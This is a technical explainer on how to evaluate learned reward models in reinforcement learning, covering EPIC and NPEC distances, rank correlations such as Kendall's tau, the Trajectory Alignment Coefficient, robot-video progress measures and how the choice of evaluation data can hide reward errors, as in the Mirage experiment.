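C(R)(s, a, s′) ≈ R(s, a, s′) + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s′, u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x) − c

where both sums run over the pairs in B_M. The state x stands in for the random next state. The last term, c, estimates the average of γR(S, A, S′). It is the same for every transition, so the Pearson distance doesn't depend on it and the researcher can leave it out, which avoids about N_M² further queries.

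The total computation is then proportional to N_V × N_M. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch, or about 1.07 billion reward queries. That would take a lot of compute if each query required running a large neural network.

Shaping cancels in this estimate even if B_M is small. Every transition uses the same pairs, so the batch's average potential replaces m throughout, leaving only a constant. Sampling error matters for rewards that really differ, because it changes how far apart they appear.

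For every transition in B_V, the estimate requires the reward an agent would have received for going from s or s′ to some unrelated state x. If a dataset records only the rewards the agent did receive, many of these values are missing, and EPIC estimates can become unstable.

The choice of D_S and D_A also matters, since an error in the reward for one transition spreads to others through the averages. Suppose a model's reward for taking action u from x to x′ is wrong by an amount λ. Gleave and colleagues show that the largest resulting change in the added terms is

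λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x′)

With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025λ. But if the error is on a step from a state to itself, and D_S gives that state a probability of one half, this rises to about 0.19λ. Spreading the probability over many states and actions therefore makes the canonical form less sensitive to any one bad output.

### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

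Instead of putting both rewards in a standard form, one could search for the shaped and scaled version of one reward that comes closest to the other. Gleave and colleagues built a baseline on this idea and called it NPEC, for Nearest Point in Equivalence Class. It is a ratio:

D_NPEC(R_A, R_B) = (smallest distance from R_B to any reward equivalent to R_A) / (smallest distance from R_B to any reward equivalent to zero)

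The distance can be the root-mean-square difference over transitions from D, or a similar measure. The rewards equivalent to zero are the pure shaping terms, so the denominator is the part of R_B that no shaping can explain. NPEC is the fraction of that part that remains after the best possible match with R_A. If the denominator is zero, NPEC is defined as zero.

The ratio doesn't depend on scale or shaping, and it lies between 0 and 1 when computed exactly. It has two disadvantages compared with EPIC. First, the distance from R_A to R_B can differ from the distance from R_B to R_A, so NPEC isn't a pseudometric. Second, nobody can check every possible potential outside tiny environments, so Gleave and colleagues represented Φ with a neural network and fitted it, the scale and a constant by gradient descent. An imperfect search overestimates both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio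 can come out too high or too low.

They tested both measures in 2020 on PointMass, a simple task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. They used each with and without a penalty on acceleration, and added a fifth reward equal to minus the distance from the origin. The transitions came from a policy that acted at random.

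A sparse reward and its dense, shaped version are equivalent, so the distance between them should be zero. The EPIC distance was less than 0.001 for both such pairs, but the estimated NPEC distance was 0.58 for one of them. The true NPEC distance is zero by definition, so the entire 0.58 is error from the search.

NPEC was also slow. The paper's main text reports that its PointMass results took 31 hours to compute, although the runtime table in the appendix lists 29,769 seconds, a little over eight hours. The appendix gives these figures for the 25 comparisons among the five rewards:

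| Method | Time | Reward queries | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small batches | 17 seconds | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full batches | 1 hour 52 minutes | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 75 million | 0.316 |

EPIC is much faster than NPEC with either full or small batches. With full batches it made about 14 times as many reward queries as NPEC, but with small batches it made fewer and still gave a far narrower interval. For comparison, training policies on all the rewards with three random seeds would have taken about four hours.

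NPEC did worse in environments with more dimensions. In Hopper and the running robot HalfCheetah, its estimates often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1. Even on a small grid, where exact computation was possible, it separated some rewards poorly. The NPEC distances from one reward to the others all fell between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

The near-zero EPIC distances in PointMass are largely expected, because shaping cancels algebraically when the program can query any transition. Nyanhongo and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with an eight-state simulation. They shaped one reward with 1,000 random potentials of magnitude up to 20, and with every transition available, the canonical value they tracked was the same each time. Because all five PointMass rewards were written by hand, the experiment is better evidence that the estimator is computationally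 feasible than that it ranks imperfect reward models correctly.

A robotics experiment gives some evidence that these invariances help with learned rewards. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, trained simulated robots on a range of skills, each with its own learned reward. Given a new task, they picked the skill whose reward had the lowest EPIC distance from the task's reward, using 1,024 samples to estimate the canonical averages. When they compared distance measures, skills chosen with EPIC earned 21.0 on average before any further training, compared with 7.9 for skills chosen with L2 distance and 8.7 for those chosen with L1 distance.

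Differences in scale alone probably don't explain the gap. The L1 and L2 versions' scores fell to 5.5 and 4.0 when Adeniji and colleagues let them learn a scaling factor. Adding a scaling factor should not make the best available match worse, so part of the problem may be the optimisation. The averages also come from only three random seeds.

### When raw correlation is enough

Canonicalisation is unnecessary if both rewards depend only on the next state. The three added terms then become γE[R(S′)] − E[R(S′)] − γE[R(S′)] = −E[R(S′)], so the canonical form is the original reward minus its average. Since adding a constant doesn't change Pearson correlation, the EPIC distance equals the raw Pearson distance.

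*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this shortcut to compare reward models with human judgements. The reward model was CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a caption such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A person labelled each image of a simulated robot 1 if the robot was kneeling and 0 if it wasn't. The shortcut needed only one label per state, whereas the full EPIC estimator would have needed rewards for huge numbers of invented transitions.

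With labels of 0 and 1, the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = (average score on goal states − average score on other states) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

where p is the share of goal states in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. A low distance means that the model separates goal states from the rest. But the result also depends on p. Suppose goal states score 2 points higher on average, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. If half the dataset consists of goal states, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If only 5% does, the same model has a correlation of 0.40 and a distance of 0.55. Distances from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even for the simplest kind of reward.

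Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. The distance to the human labels fell smoothly as the models got larger. But when they trained robots on each model, the success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The distance ranked the models sensibly but didn't show at what point training would start to work.

The shortcut also shows that EPIC doesn't fix the problem with the squared rewards. If those rewards depend only on the next state, the EPIC distance over the four transitions is the raw Pearson distance, about 0.17. This would count as close agreement in many comparisons, but the model gives the worse trajectory a return of 25 and the better one 18. Detecting that reversal requires summing the rewards along each trajectory before comparing them, as episode return correlation does.

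## Comparing how reward models rank whole trajectories

An agent tries to maximise its return, so a researcher can add up each reward model's outputs along whole trajectories and compare the totals. This catches the fault in the squared rewards, where every reward kept its rank but the better trajectory got the lower return. A model that gives all its reward at the last step would do poorly in a comparison of transitions, but without discounting it can still give every trajectory the right return. People can also provide the reference by comparing whole trajectories.

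### Episode return correlation

Gleave and colleagues call the simplest method episode return correlation. The researcher draws trajectories from a fixed distribution, calculates each one's return under both reward functions, and computes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. The justification is that if one reward's returns are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of one return against the other, and the correlation measures how close such a plot is to a straight line.

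The calculation takes little compute. For 200 trajectories of 20 steps, it requires 4,000 outputs from each model, all for transitions that actually happened. EPIC can require millions of outputs, many of them for transitions that no agent could make.

Suppose four trajectories have these returns:

| Trajectory | True return | Model's return | True rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
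| Second | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The mean true return is 5.5 and the mean model return is 4.5. The products of the deviations from these means sum to 33, and the squared deviations sum to 45 and 35. The Pearson correlation is therefore 33/√(45 × 35), or about 0.83, and the distance is 0.29.

Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. For n trajectories without ties it is

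ρ_S = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a trajectory's two ranks. Here two trajectories are one place out, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Kendall's tau compares the trajectories two at a time. Let C be the number of pairs that the model and the reference order alike and D the number they order oppositely. With n trajectories there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

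τ = (C − D) / N

The model orders five of the example's six pairs correctly but swaps the second and third trajectories, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual score on language-model benchmarks, is simply C/N, here 5/6. When there are no ties, every pair that isn't right is wrong, so D = N − C and

τ = (C − (N − C)) / N = 2C/N − 1 = 2 × accuracy − 1

A Kendall's tau of 0.5 means that 75% of trajectory pairs are in the right order, and random guessing gives a tau of about 0. Readers comparing papers need to check which measure each one reports, because a tau of 0.67 is equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Bewley and colleagues used tau for their shared flight trajectories.

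Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau usually rank reward models similarly, but Spearman squares the difference between each trajectory's true and predicted rank, so it penalises one large error more heavily. If a model moves the best of four trajectories to last place and keeps the others in order, tau is 0 and the Spearman correlation is −0.2.

### What a tie is worth

Reward models produce ties when their outputs are coarse, such as whole-number grades, and people produce them when they see no difference between two attempts. The formula above, which statisticians call tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong but keeps it in the denominator. Tau-b adjusts the denominator instead:

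τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

- X is the number of pairs tied only by the model.
- Y is the number of pairs tied only in the reference.

If the model in the example gives the second and third trajectories the same return, C is 5, D is 0 and X is 1. Tau-b is then 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91, well above the 0.67 for ordering them wrongly:

| Model's returns | Accuracy, with a tie counting half | tau-a | tau-b |
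|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 5, 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 9, 4, 4, 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Tau-b favors ties over uncertain orderings. Ordering the tied pair by coin flip would give a tau of 1 or 0.67, an average of 0.83, which is exactly what tau-a gives for the tie. Under tau-b, the tie is the better choice unless the model has at least a 74% chance of ordering the pair correctly. The last row is more worrying because that model only separates the best trajectory from the rest, yet it gets a higher tau-b than the model that orders five of the six pairs correctly. It would give a policy in training no guidance about the other three trajectories. If a model gives every trajectory the same return, tau-b is 0/0 and so undefined. An evaluator who uses tau-b should therefore report how many ties each model produces.

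Tau-a cannot reach 1 when the reference contains ties, unless the evaluator drops the tied pairs. For example, if a dataset has two failed, two mediocre and two successful attempts, 3 of the 15 pairs are tied in the reference, so a perfect model scores 12/15 = 0.8 with those pairs included.

### The start-state fault

All these measures can go wrong when trajectories begin in different states. Potential shaping with a potential Φ changes the return of a trajectory of T steps to

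G′(τ) = G(τ) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If all trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, shaping adds the same amount to every return, so no correlation or ranking changes. For infinite trajectories with γ below 1, only the start state needs to be the same. If the start states vary, shaping raises some returns and lowers others.

Suppose the first and third trajectories start in state X, the other two start in Y, and the potential Φ is zero at the end of every trajectory. Shaping the true reward with Φ(X) = 20 and Φ(Y) = 0 changes the true returns from (10, 7, 4, 1) to (−10, 7, −16, 1). The two rewards are equivalent, but the Pearson correlation between their returns is −0.12 and tau is 0.

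Shaping can also make opposite rewards appear to agree. The returns under the true reward and its negative have a correlation of −1. Shaping both rewards with Φ(X) = 100 changes the returns to (−90, 7, −96, 1) and (−110, −7, −104, −1), which have a correlation of 0.99 because they now depend mostly on where each trajectory began. Shaping the two rewards with opposite potentials would push the correlation towards −1. Gleave and colleagues point out that the distance can take any value between 0 and 1.

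The fault appeared in their PointMass experiment, where the agent's starting position varied. The return-correlation distance between a sparse reward and an equivalent shaped version was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. A measure unaffected by shaping would have given a correlation of 1.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by starting every trajectory in the same state, or by comparing only pairs that share a start state. Another option is to subtract from each return the average return of all trajectories with the same start state, which cancels Φ(s₀). The subtraction loses little information, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

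### Segment length and discounting

Researchers often compare short segments instead of whole episodes, and then the end state also affects the ranking. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is still 0.61 after 50 steps, so most of the end state's potential remains in the return. The factor falls below 0.01 only after about 460 steps. Short segments from the same start can therefore be ranked in the wrong order just because they end in different states.

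Segments of unequal length cause another difficulty, because adding a positive constant to every reward favours the longer ones. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) handles this by comparing the average reward per step. The average suits the paper's racing task, which is long enough to resemble one that never ends. It would be a bad choice for tasks where the goal is to finish quickly. If a maze reward is −1 per step until the exit, a 10-step escape and a 20-step escape have returns of −10 and −20, but the same average.

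The discount factor can change the ranking too. Suppose one trajectory earns a reward of 5 immediately and another earns 10 after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth about 6.1 and the second trajectory ranks higher, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.05 and the first ranks higher. The evaluator should use the discount factor that the policy will train with.

### Near-ties and errors at the top

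Trajectories are harder to rank when their true rewards are close. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a reward model trained on camera images of simulated robots ranked pairs correctly more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7. Its tau was much lower on random behaviour than on expert behaviour, although it had trained on both. Random trajectories earn little reward throughout, so their correct order depends on tiny differences. Those differences still matter because a policy trained from scratch behaves randomly at first.

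Expert data can cause the same problem when the evaluator compares returns. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the reward model trained on preferences had a return-correlation distance from the true reward of 0.025 on random trajectories and 0.36 on expert ones. For one of the rewards learned from demonstrations, which later produced poor policies, the distances were 0.55 and 0.52. The worse model's distance was therefore 22 times the better model's on random trajectories, but only about 1.4 times on expert ones. This is probably because expert returns are all similar, so small errors account for much more of the variation.

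Tau also counts every pair equally, while training pushes a policy towards the trajectories that the model scores highest. Suppose a model ranks the worst of 100 trajectories first and orders the other 99 perfectly. It gets 99 of 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, its tau is 0.96 and its Spearman correlation is 0.94. A policy that learned to match the trajectory this model scores highest would behave like the worst trajectory in the dataset. Errors among the best trajectories are also easy to miss. Reversing the top five puts only ten pairs in the wrong order and gives a tau of 0.996, the same as reversing the bottom five. It is therefore sensible to check separately the true returns of the trajectories that each model ranks highest.

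### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses tau-b to measure agreement with human judgement. A person ranks some items, and the researcher computes each item's expected return under a reward function and a discount factor. The coefficient is the tau-b between the two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The person needn't rank every item, since the calculation uses only the pairs they compared.

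An item can be a single trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. Ranking distributions can reveal faults in the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which ranking single trajectories can't. In the driving example, the reward function ranks a safe drive (10), a parked car (0) and a crash (−50) in the order most people would, so the coefficient for these three is 1. Adding the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash makes six pairs. The function gets one wrong, ranking the gamble above the parked car, and the coefficient drops to 0.67. It ranks driving above parking whenever 10 − 60p is above zero, where p is the chance of a crash, so whenever that chance is below one in six.

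Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks that never end and a discount factor below 1, multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it never changes the coefficient. They also prove that potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two items in every compared pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Shaping lowers an item's expected return by the average potential of its starting states, so two items with the same starting distribution lose the same amount. If the distributions differ, some potential can always reverse their order. Suppose item A starts in state X 60% of the time, item B starts there 40% of the time, and A's expected return is higher by 1. A potential of c in X and zero elsewhere lowers A's expected return by 0.6c and B's by 0.4c, so any c above 5 puts B ahead. The coefficient therefore has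 the same start-state fault, and evaluators have to avoid it when they choose the items.

Since people can't rank thousands of trajectories, the measure is practical only if a few are enough. Muslimani and colleagues checked this with 54 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid world in which an agent tries to spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while it is thirsty. They computed each function's coefficient on a small set of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, then measured with Kendall's tau how similarly the two sets ranked the functions:

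| Trajectories in the small set | Average tau with the result from 1,200 | Standard deviation over 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.828 means that ranking reward functions with 12 trajectories puts about one pair in eleven in a different order. That is good enough to rule out bad candidates but not to choose between close ones. These trajectories came from partly trained agents, with equal numbers of low, medium and high returns. A random dozen from a harder task would probably do worse.

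The study of 11 practitioners used the same grid world. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions at a time. Each person made four choices under each of three conditions: seeing the functions alone, the functions with their coefficients, and the functions with their coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice was a success if agents trained on the chosen function did better than those trained on the other.

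The success rate was 0.65 with the functions alone, 0.93 with the coefficients (p = 0.01) and 0.95 with the plot as well (p = 0.006). With the functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficients and to 1.83 when the plot was added. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficients, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The measured times also excluded the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

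The choices were easier than these figures suggest. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one function produced agents with an average final score of about 30 to 52, while the other's agents scored below 2. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people reject very poor reward functions, but not that it helps them pick the better of two good ones. The "expert" was the task's own evaluation metric, so its ranking also matched the test of success more closely than a real person's would.

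### Training on the coefficient

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up first published in January 2026, Muslimani, Du and colleagues moved to a harder design problem. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the returns their weights gave to the trajectories in the clips, and some also saw the coefficient.

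Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had the coefficient and 20% of the time when they did not (p = 0.042). These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, and the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient hardly reduced the labour, since participants who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 without it.

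The researchers therefore looked for a way to let a computer adjust the weights. Standard training methods need a smooth objective, and the coefficient changes in jumps, when a pair switches order. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is

E[y tanh(αΔG)]

- y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory, −1 if they preferred the second and 0 for a tie.
- ΔG is the first trajectory's return minus the second's, under the reward model.
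- tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.
- α sets how steep the S is. As α grows, the expression approaches the coefficient itself, provided there are no ties.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual loss, cross-entropy with the Bradley-Terry model, mainly on pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. If the model scores the preferred trajectory lower by 3, the cross-entropy loss has a slope of about 0.95, so the pair still has a strong effect on training. Soft-TAC with α = 1 has a slope of about 0.01, so the pair has almost no effect. This helps if the label is a mistake or the model lacks the features to explain it, but hurts if the label is right and the model could have learned from it.

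Soft-TAC's landing rate of 70% was not significantly better than the 50% for cross-entropy. On Hopper, the two losses had similar average returns, 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for cross-entropy. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Soft-TAC scored −23.3 and cross-entropy −30.6, a difference just short of significance. Both losses led to much lower returns than training on the true rewards, which reached 2,540 on Hopper and −3.5 on Reacher.

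The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time and used them to train a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Training with Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and training with cross-entropy produced 0.5, while the designers' default was 1.0. The average lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the low cross-entropy weight to a subset of misclassified pairs whose large slopes cancelled out those of the other pairs.

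Using the coefficient as a training objective makes it less useful as a test. A model trained to raise it will tend to score well on its own training pairs, so a fair comparison needs pairs that no candidate has trained on.

### Screening rewards without training a policy

Training a production-quality Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so Ma and colleagues use the coefficient to screen out unpromising reward functions first. Their formula leaves out ties and reduces to 2 × accuracy − 1. A language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions, and only those that agree best with earlier preferences are used for training. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, then compares the resulting drivers, and its choices are added to the preferences for the next round. The filter cannot be used in the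 first round, when there are no preferences yet, and later it can only be as good as the vision-language model's judgement.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* goes further and uses the coefficient in place of policy training. Language models first propose features of a task, such as hospital capacity and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then invents trajectories by picking a total for each feature, collects preferences between them and fits the weights. No agent acts in the environment during this process. The researchers evaluate the learned reward by measuring how similarly it and a known true reward rank 500 real trajectories, all with the same start state.

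In a simulation of insulin dosing, the method reached a coefficient of 0.85 with a realistic written description of the goal and a language model labelling the preferences. Asking a language model to write the reward function directly from the same description gave 0.27. Ignoring ties, the method ranked about 93% of pairs of trajectories correctly, compared with 64% for the directly written reward. In traffic control, the method reached 0.97 for one true reward but only 0.20 for another, even with a very detailed description of each.

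The 500 trajectories behind these figures come from checkpoints of a policy that was learning the true reward, so they probably contain few of the odd behaviours that a faulty reward might encourage. In a separate set of experiments, the researchers generated preferences from a stand-in for the true reward, which they had fitted to the same 500 trajectories. This leaked some information about the test into the labels, so the results with language-model labels are more convincing. The researchers didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so it is unknown how well an agent would dose insulin if trained on a reward with a coefficient of 0.85.

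### Ranking the frames of a robot video

Most videos of real robots come without a ground-truth reward. Developers of reward models for robots often use elapsed time as a substitute, because a competent robot should get closer to its goal as time passes. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, turned this idea into a measure called Value-Order Correlation. A model estimates how complete the task is in each frame, and the measure is the rank correlation between those estimates and the frames' order in the video. The measure assumes an expert video, in which progress at frame t out of T is t/T.

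A model can get a perfect correlation by counting frames. Ma and colleagues found that vision-language models given frames in order tended to output steadily rising values for every video, however badly the robot was doing. Their remedy, Generative Value Learning, shuffles the frames so that a high correlation has to come from what the frames show. The model is given the first frame as an anchor, because many videos look just as plausible backwards, and then estimates a completion percentage for each of the other frames in random order.

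In 2024, the method produced mostly high correlations with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. Later work suggests that this result depended on the model. *TOPReward* (2026) applied the same method to Molmo2-8B, a smaller open model, and found correlations near zero, although a different way of estimating progress with that model worked better.

Some later evaluations do not hide the order of the frames, and *FLORA* (2026) states that progress growing linearly with time gets a perfect score on its version of the measure. Some papers, including *FLORA* and *Robometer* (2026), also use Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation but keep the measure's name. For five frames with values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the rank correlation with time is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.93, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

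Even with shuffled frames, the measure covers only the order of frames within a video. A model's scores could rise from 0 to 0.1 on a successful attempt and from 0.5 to 0.6 on a failed one, and both would get a perfect correlation although the failure scores higher throughout. Elapsed time is also the wrong reference when a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, because real progress falls and then rises. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a 2026 survey, concludes that a high score on successful videos supports only a claim about ordering, and that showing a model can recognise reversals requires tests that contain them.

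*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) follows that approach. It computes Value-Order Correlation only on clean successes. On videos with retries, it checks whether the value drops at the mistake and rebounds afterwards. On all videos, it checks whether the final value predicts success or failure. *SRPO* (2025) had already combined 700 successful and 300 failed trajectories in one benchmark and measured how far apart the two groups' final values were.

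Other evaluations rank whole trajectories, as in the rest of reward-model research. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need data on bad behaviour, ranks trajectories by the sum of each model's rewards and compares the result with human rankings. The *Robometer* project built a test set that *RynnValue* (2026) describes as 976 trajectories from six datasets, with failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at each task. A model's score is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-a) between its ranking of the attempts and their order from failed to successful.

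On that test the full *Robometer* model, which also learns from comparisons between trajectories, gets an average tau of 0.655. A version that learns only to predict progress gets 0.292. Ignoring ties, this means they order about 83% and 65% of pairs correctly. Learning only to track progress, which is roughly what Value-Order Correlation measures, therefore left this model ranking attempts poorly. *Grana* (2026), however, also fine-tuned a model on progress alone and reached 0.688, after first training it on detailed progress labels from other data. Without that first stage the same model got 0.529.

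## Building an evaluation dataset with broad state coverage

A correlation or ranking can reveal a reward model's errors only on behaviour that the dataset contains, so choosing what to record matters as much as choosing the measure.

### What a dataset has to cover

Coverage describes which transitions a dataset contains and how often each kind occurs. Gleave and colleagues point out that a state's reward has no effect on the EPIC distance if the state never appears in the samples. The effect is usually close to zero when the state appears only once in a million transitions.

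No dataset can cover everything. Even if each of the 37 numbers that describe a state in the flight simulator of Bewley and colleagues could take only two values, there would be about 137 billion states. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones. Bewley and colleagues want the states spread widely and the trajectories to range from good to bad. In practice, a dataset should include:

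- Common states, because most policies pass through them.
- Rare states, especially where mistakes are costly, such as an aircraft close to the ground.
- Good, middling and bad behaviour, because a policy usually starts out bad and the reward model has to guide it at every stage.
- Places where a reward model might give far too much reward. Training pushes a policy towards them, even if no sensible policy would go there.

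A dataset can cover states well and actions badly, or the reverse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a random policy tries a good range of actions, but only in the states it can reach. A fixed rule always takes the same action in a given state, so its data contain nothing about the other actions.

Expert data are narrow in both respects. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), a study of inverse reinforcement learning, adds a second dataset from a policy that explores more, in order to learn how the environment behaves where the expert never goes. An evaluator can add the same kind of data to broaden coverage.

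### How a rare error disappears from the score

Suppose a model copies the reference reward exactly, except in one region where it adds λ standard deviations of the reference reward. The region accounts for a share q of the transitions, and the average reference reward there is the same as everywhere else. The Pearson correlation between the model and the reference is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + λ²q(1 − q))

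With an error of ten standard deviations, the results are:

| Share of transitions in the faulty region | Correlation | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. A policy that found the region could stay there and collect the extra reward at every step, but someone who evaluated the model on data like the third row's would consider it excellent.

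A small dataset may miss a rarely visited region. If one transition in 10,000 falls there, a sample of 4,000 independent transitions has a 67% chance of containing none. The chance is higher for transitions from real trajectories, because visits to a region come in clusters.

Very broad data can also hide an error. If most of the sampled transitions are impossible, each realistic region makes up a smaller share of the data, and q falls.

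### Random, expert and mixed data in PointMaze

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They collected three kinds of data:

- Random data came from a policy that picked every action at random.
- Expert data came from a policy trained on the true reward, which went almost directly to the goal.
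- Mixed data came from an agent that switched between the random and expert policies with a probability of 5% at each step, so it followed each one for 20 steps at a time on average.

The comparison covered four learned rewards. Regress learned to predict the true reward from labels, and Pref learned from preferences between short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy called the generator to imitate an expert while a reward model learns to distinguish the generator's behavior from the expert's. AIRL SO's reward depends only on the state, while AIRL SA's also depends on the action.

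The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of new policies trained on that reward. The second maze has its wall in a different place.

| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixed data | Return, original maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
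| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL SO | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL SA | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The four learned rewards ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data, and each distance changed by less than a factor of two. NPEC, which searches for the nearest equivalent reward, was far less stable. Its distance for AIRL SO was 96 times its distance for Pref on random data, but only twice as large on expert data.

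The distances also separated the rewards that produced good policies from those that didn't, even in the second maze, where a policy trained for the original maze runs into the wall. This was an easy test, because two of the rewards were very good and two were very bad. The distances did not reliably rank the two good rewards, because Regress was always closer to the true reward but Pref produced better policies in the second maze.

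As mentioned earlier, the policies trained jointly with the AIRL rewards, called generators, succeeded where new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators took, but not on the different transitions a new policy takes as it learns.

The expert data cast some doubt on this explanation. An expert should move much as the generators did, yet AIRL SA's distance on expert data corresponds to a correlation of −0.73. EPIC's canonicalisation may partly explain this, because it also queries rewards for jumps between states that no agent made. The generators may also have learned mostly from earlier versions of the rewards, in which case their success is weak evidence about the final versions.

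### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own measures. It is identical to the true reward except near one state, where it gives more than the agent can earn at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that state because it is far from where the agent starts and on the other side of the wall, and the expert's route doesn't pass through it.

| Data | EPIC distance × 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
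|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 | 3.5 to 35.2 |
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Mixed | 397 | 381 to 414 |

Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. But a researcher who used either random or expert data to pick the reward closest to the true one would have chosen Mirage over all four learned rewards. On expert data, Mirage's estimated distance from the true reward was the same as the true reward's distance from itself.

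The mixed data exposed the fault because switching policies partway through an episode let the agent reach new places. The expert policy often took it around the wall, and the random policy then made it stray from the goal. Combining complete random episodes with complete expert episodes would not have worked nearly as well, because the mirage state's share of the combined data would have been between its tiny shares in the two original datasets.

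Even the mixed data don't rank Mirage perfectly, since its distance is slightly smaller than AIRL SO's although its policies did worse. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data still place Mirage among the bad rewards. A fault in another part of the maze might still have gone undetected, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Deliberately bad data

The appendix to the same paper reports EPIC distances on four distributions that the researchers expected to work badly:

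- Shuffled data combine states, actions and next states drawn independently from random trajectories.
- Ind draws every component of a state and next state from a normal distribution, so most transitions are physically impossible.
- Jail confines a random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
- The bad policy goes to the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Bad policy |
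|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Pref | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL SO | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL SA | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
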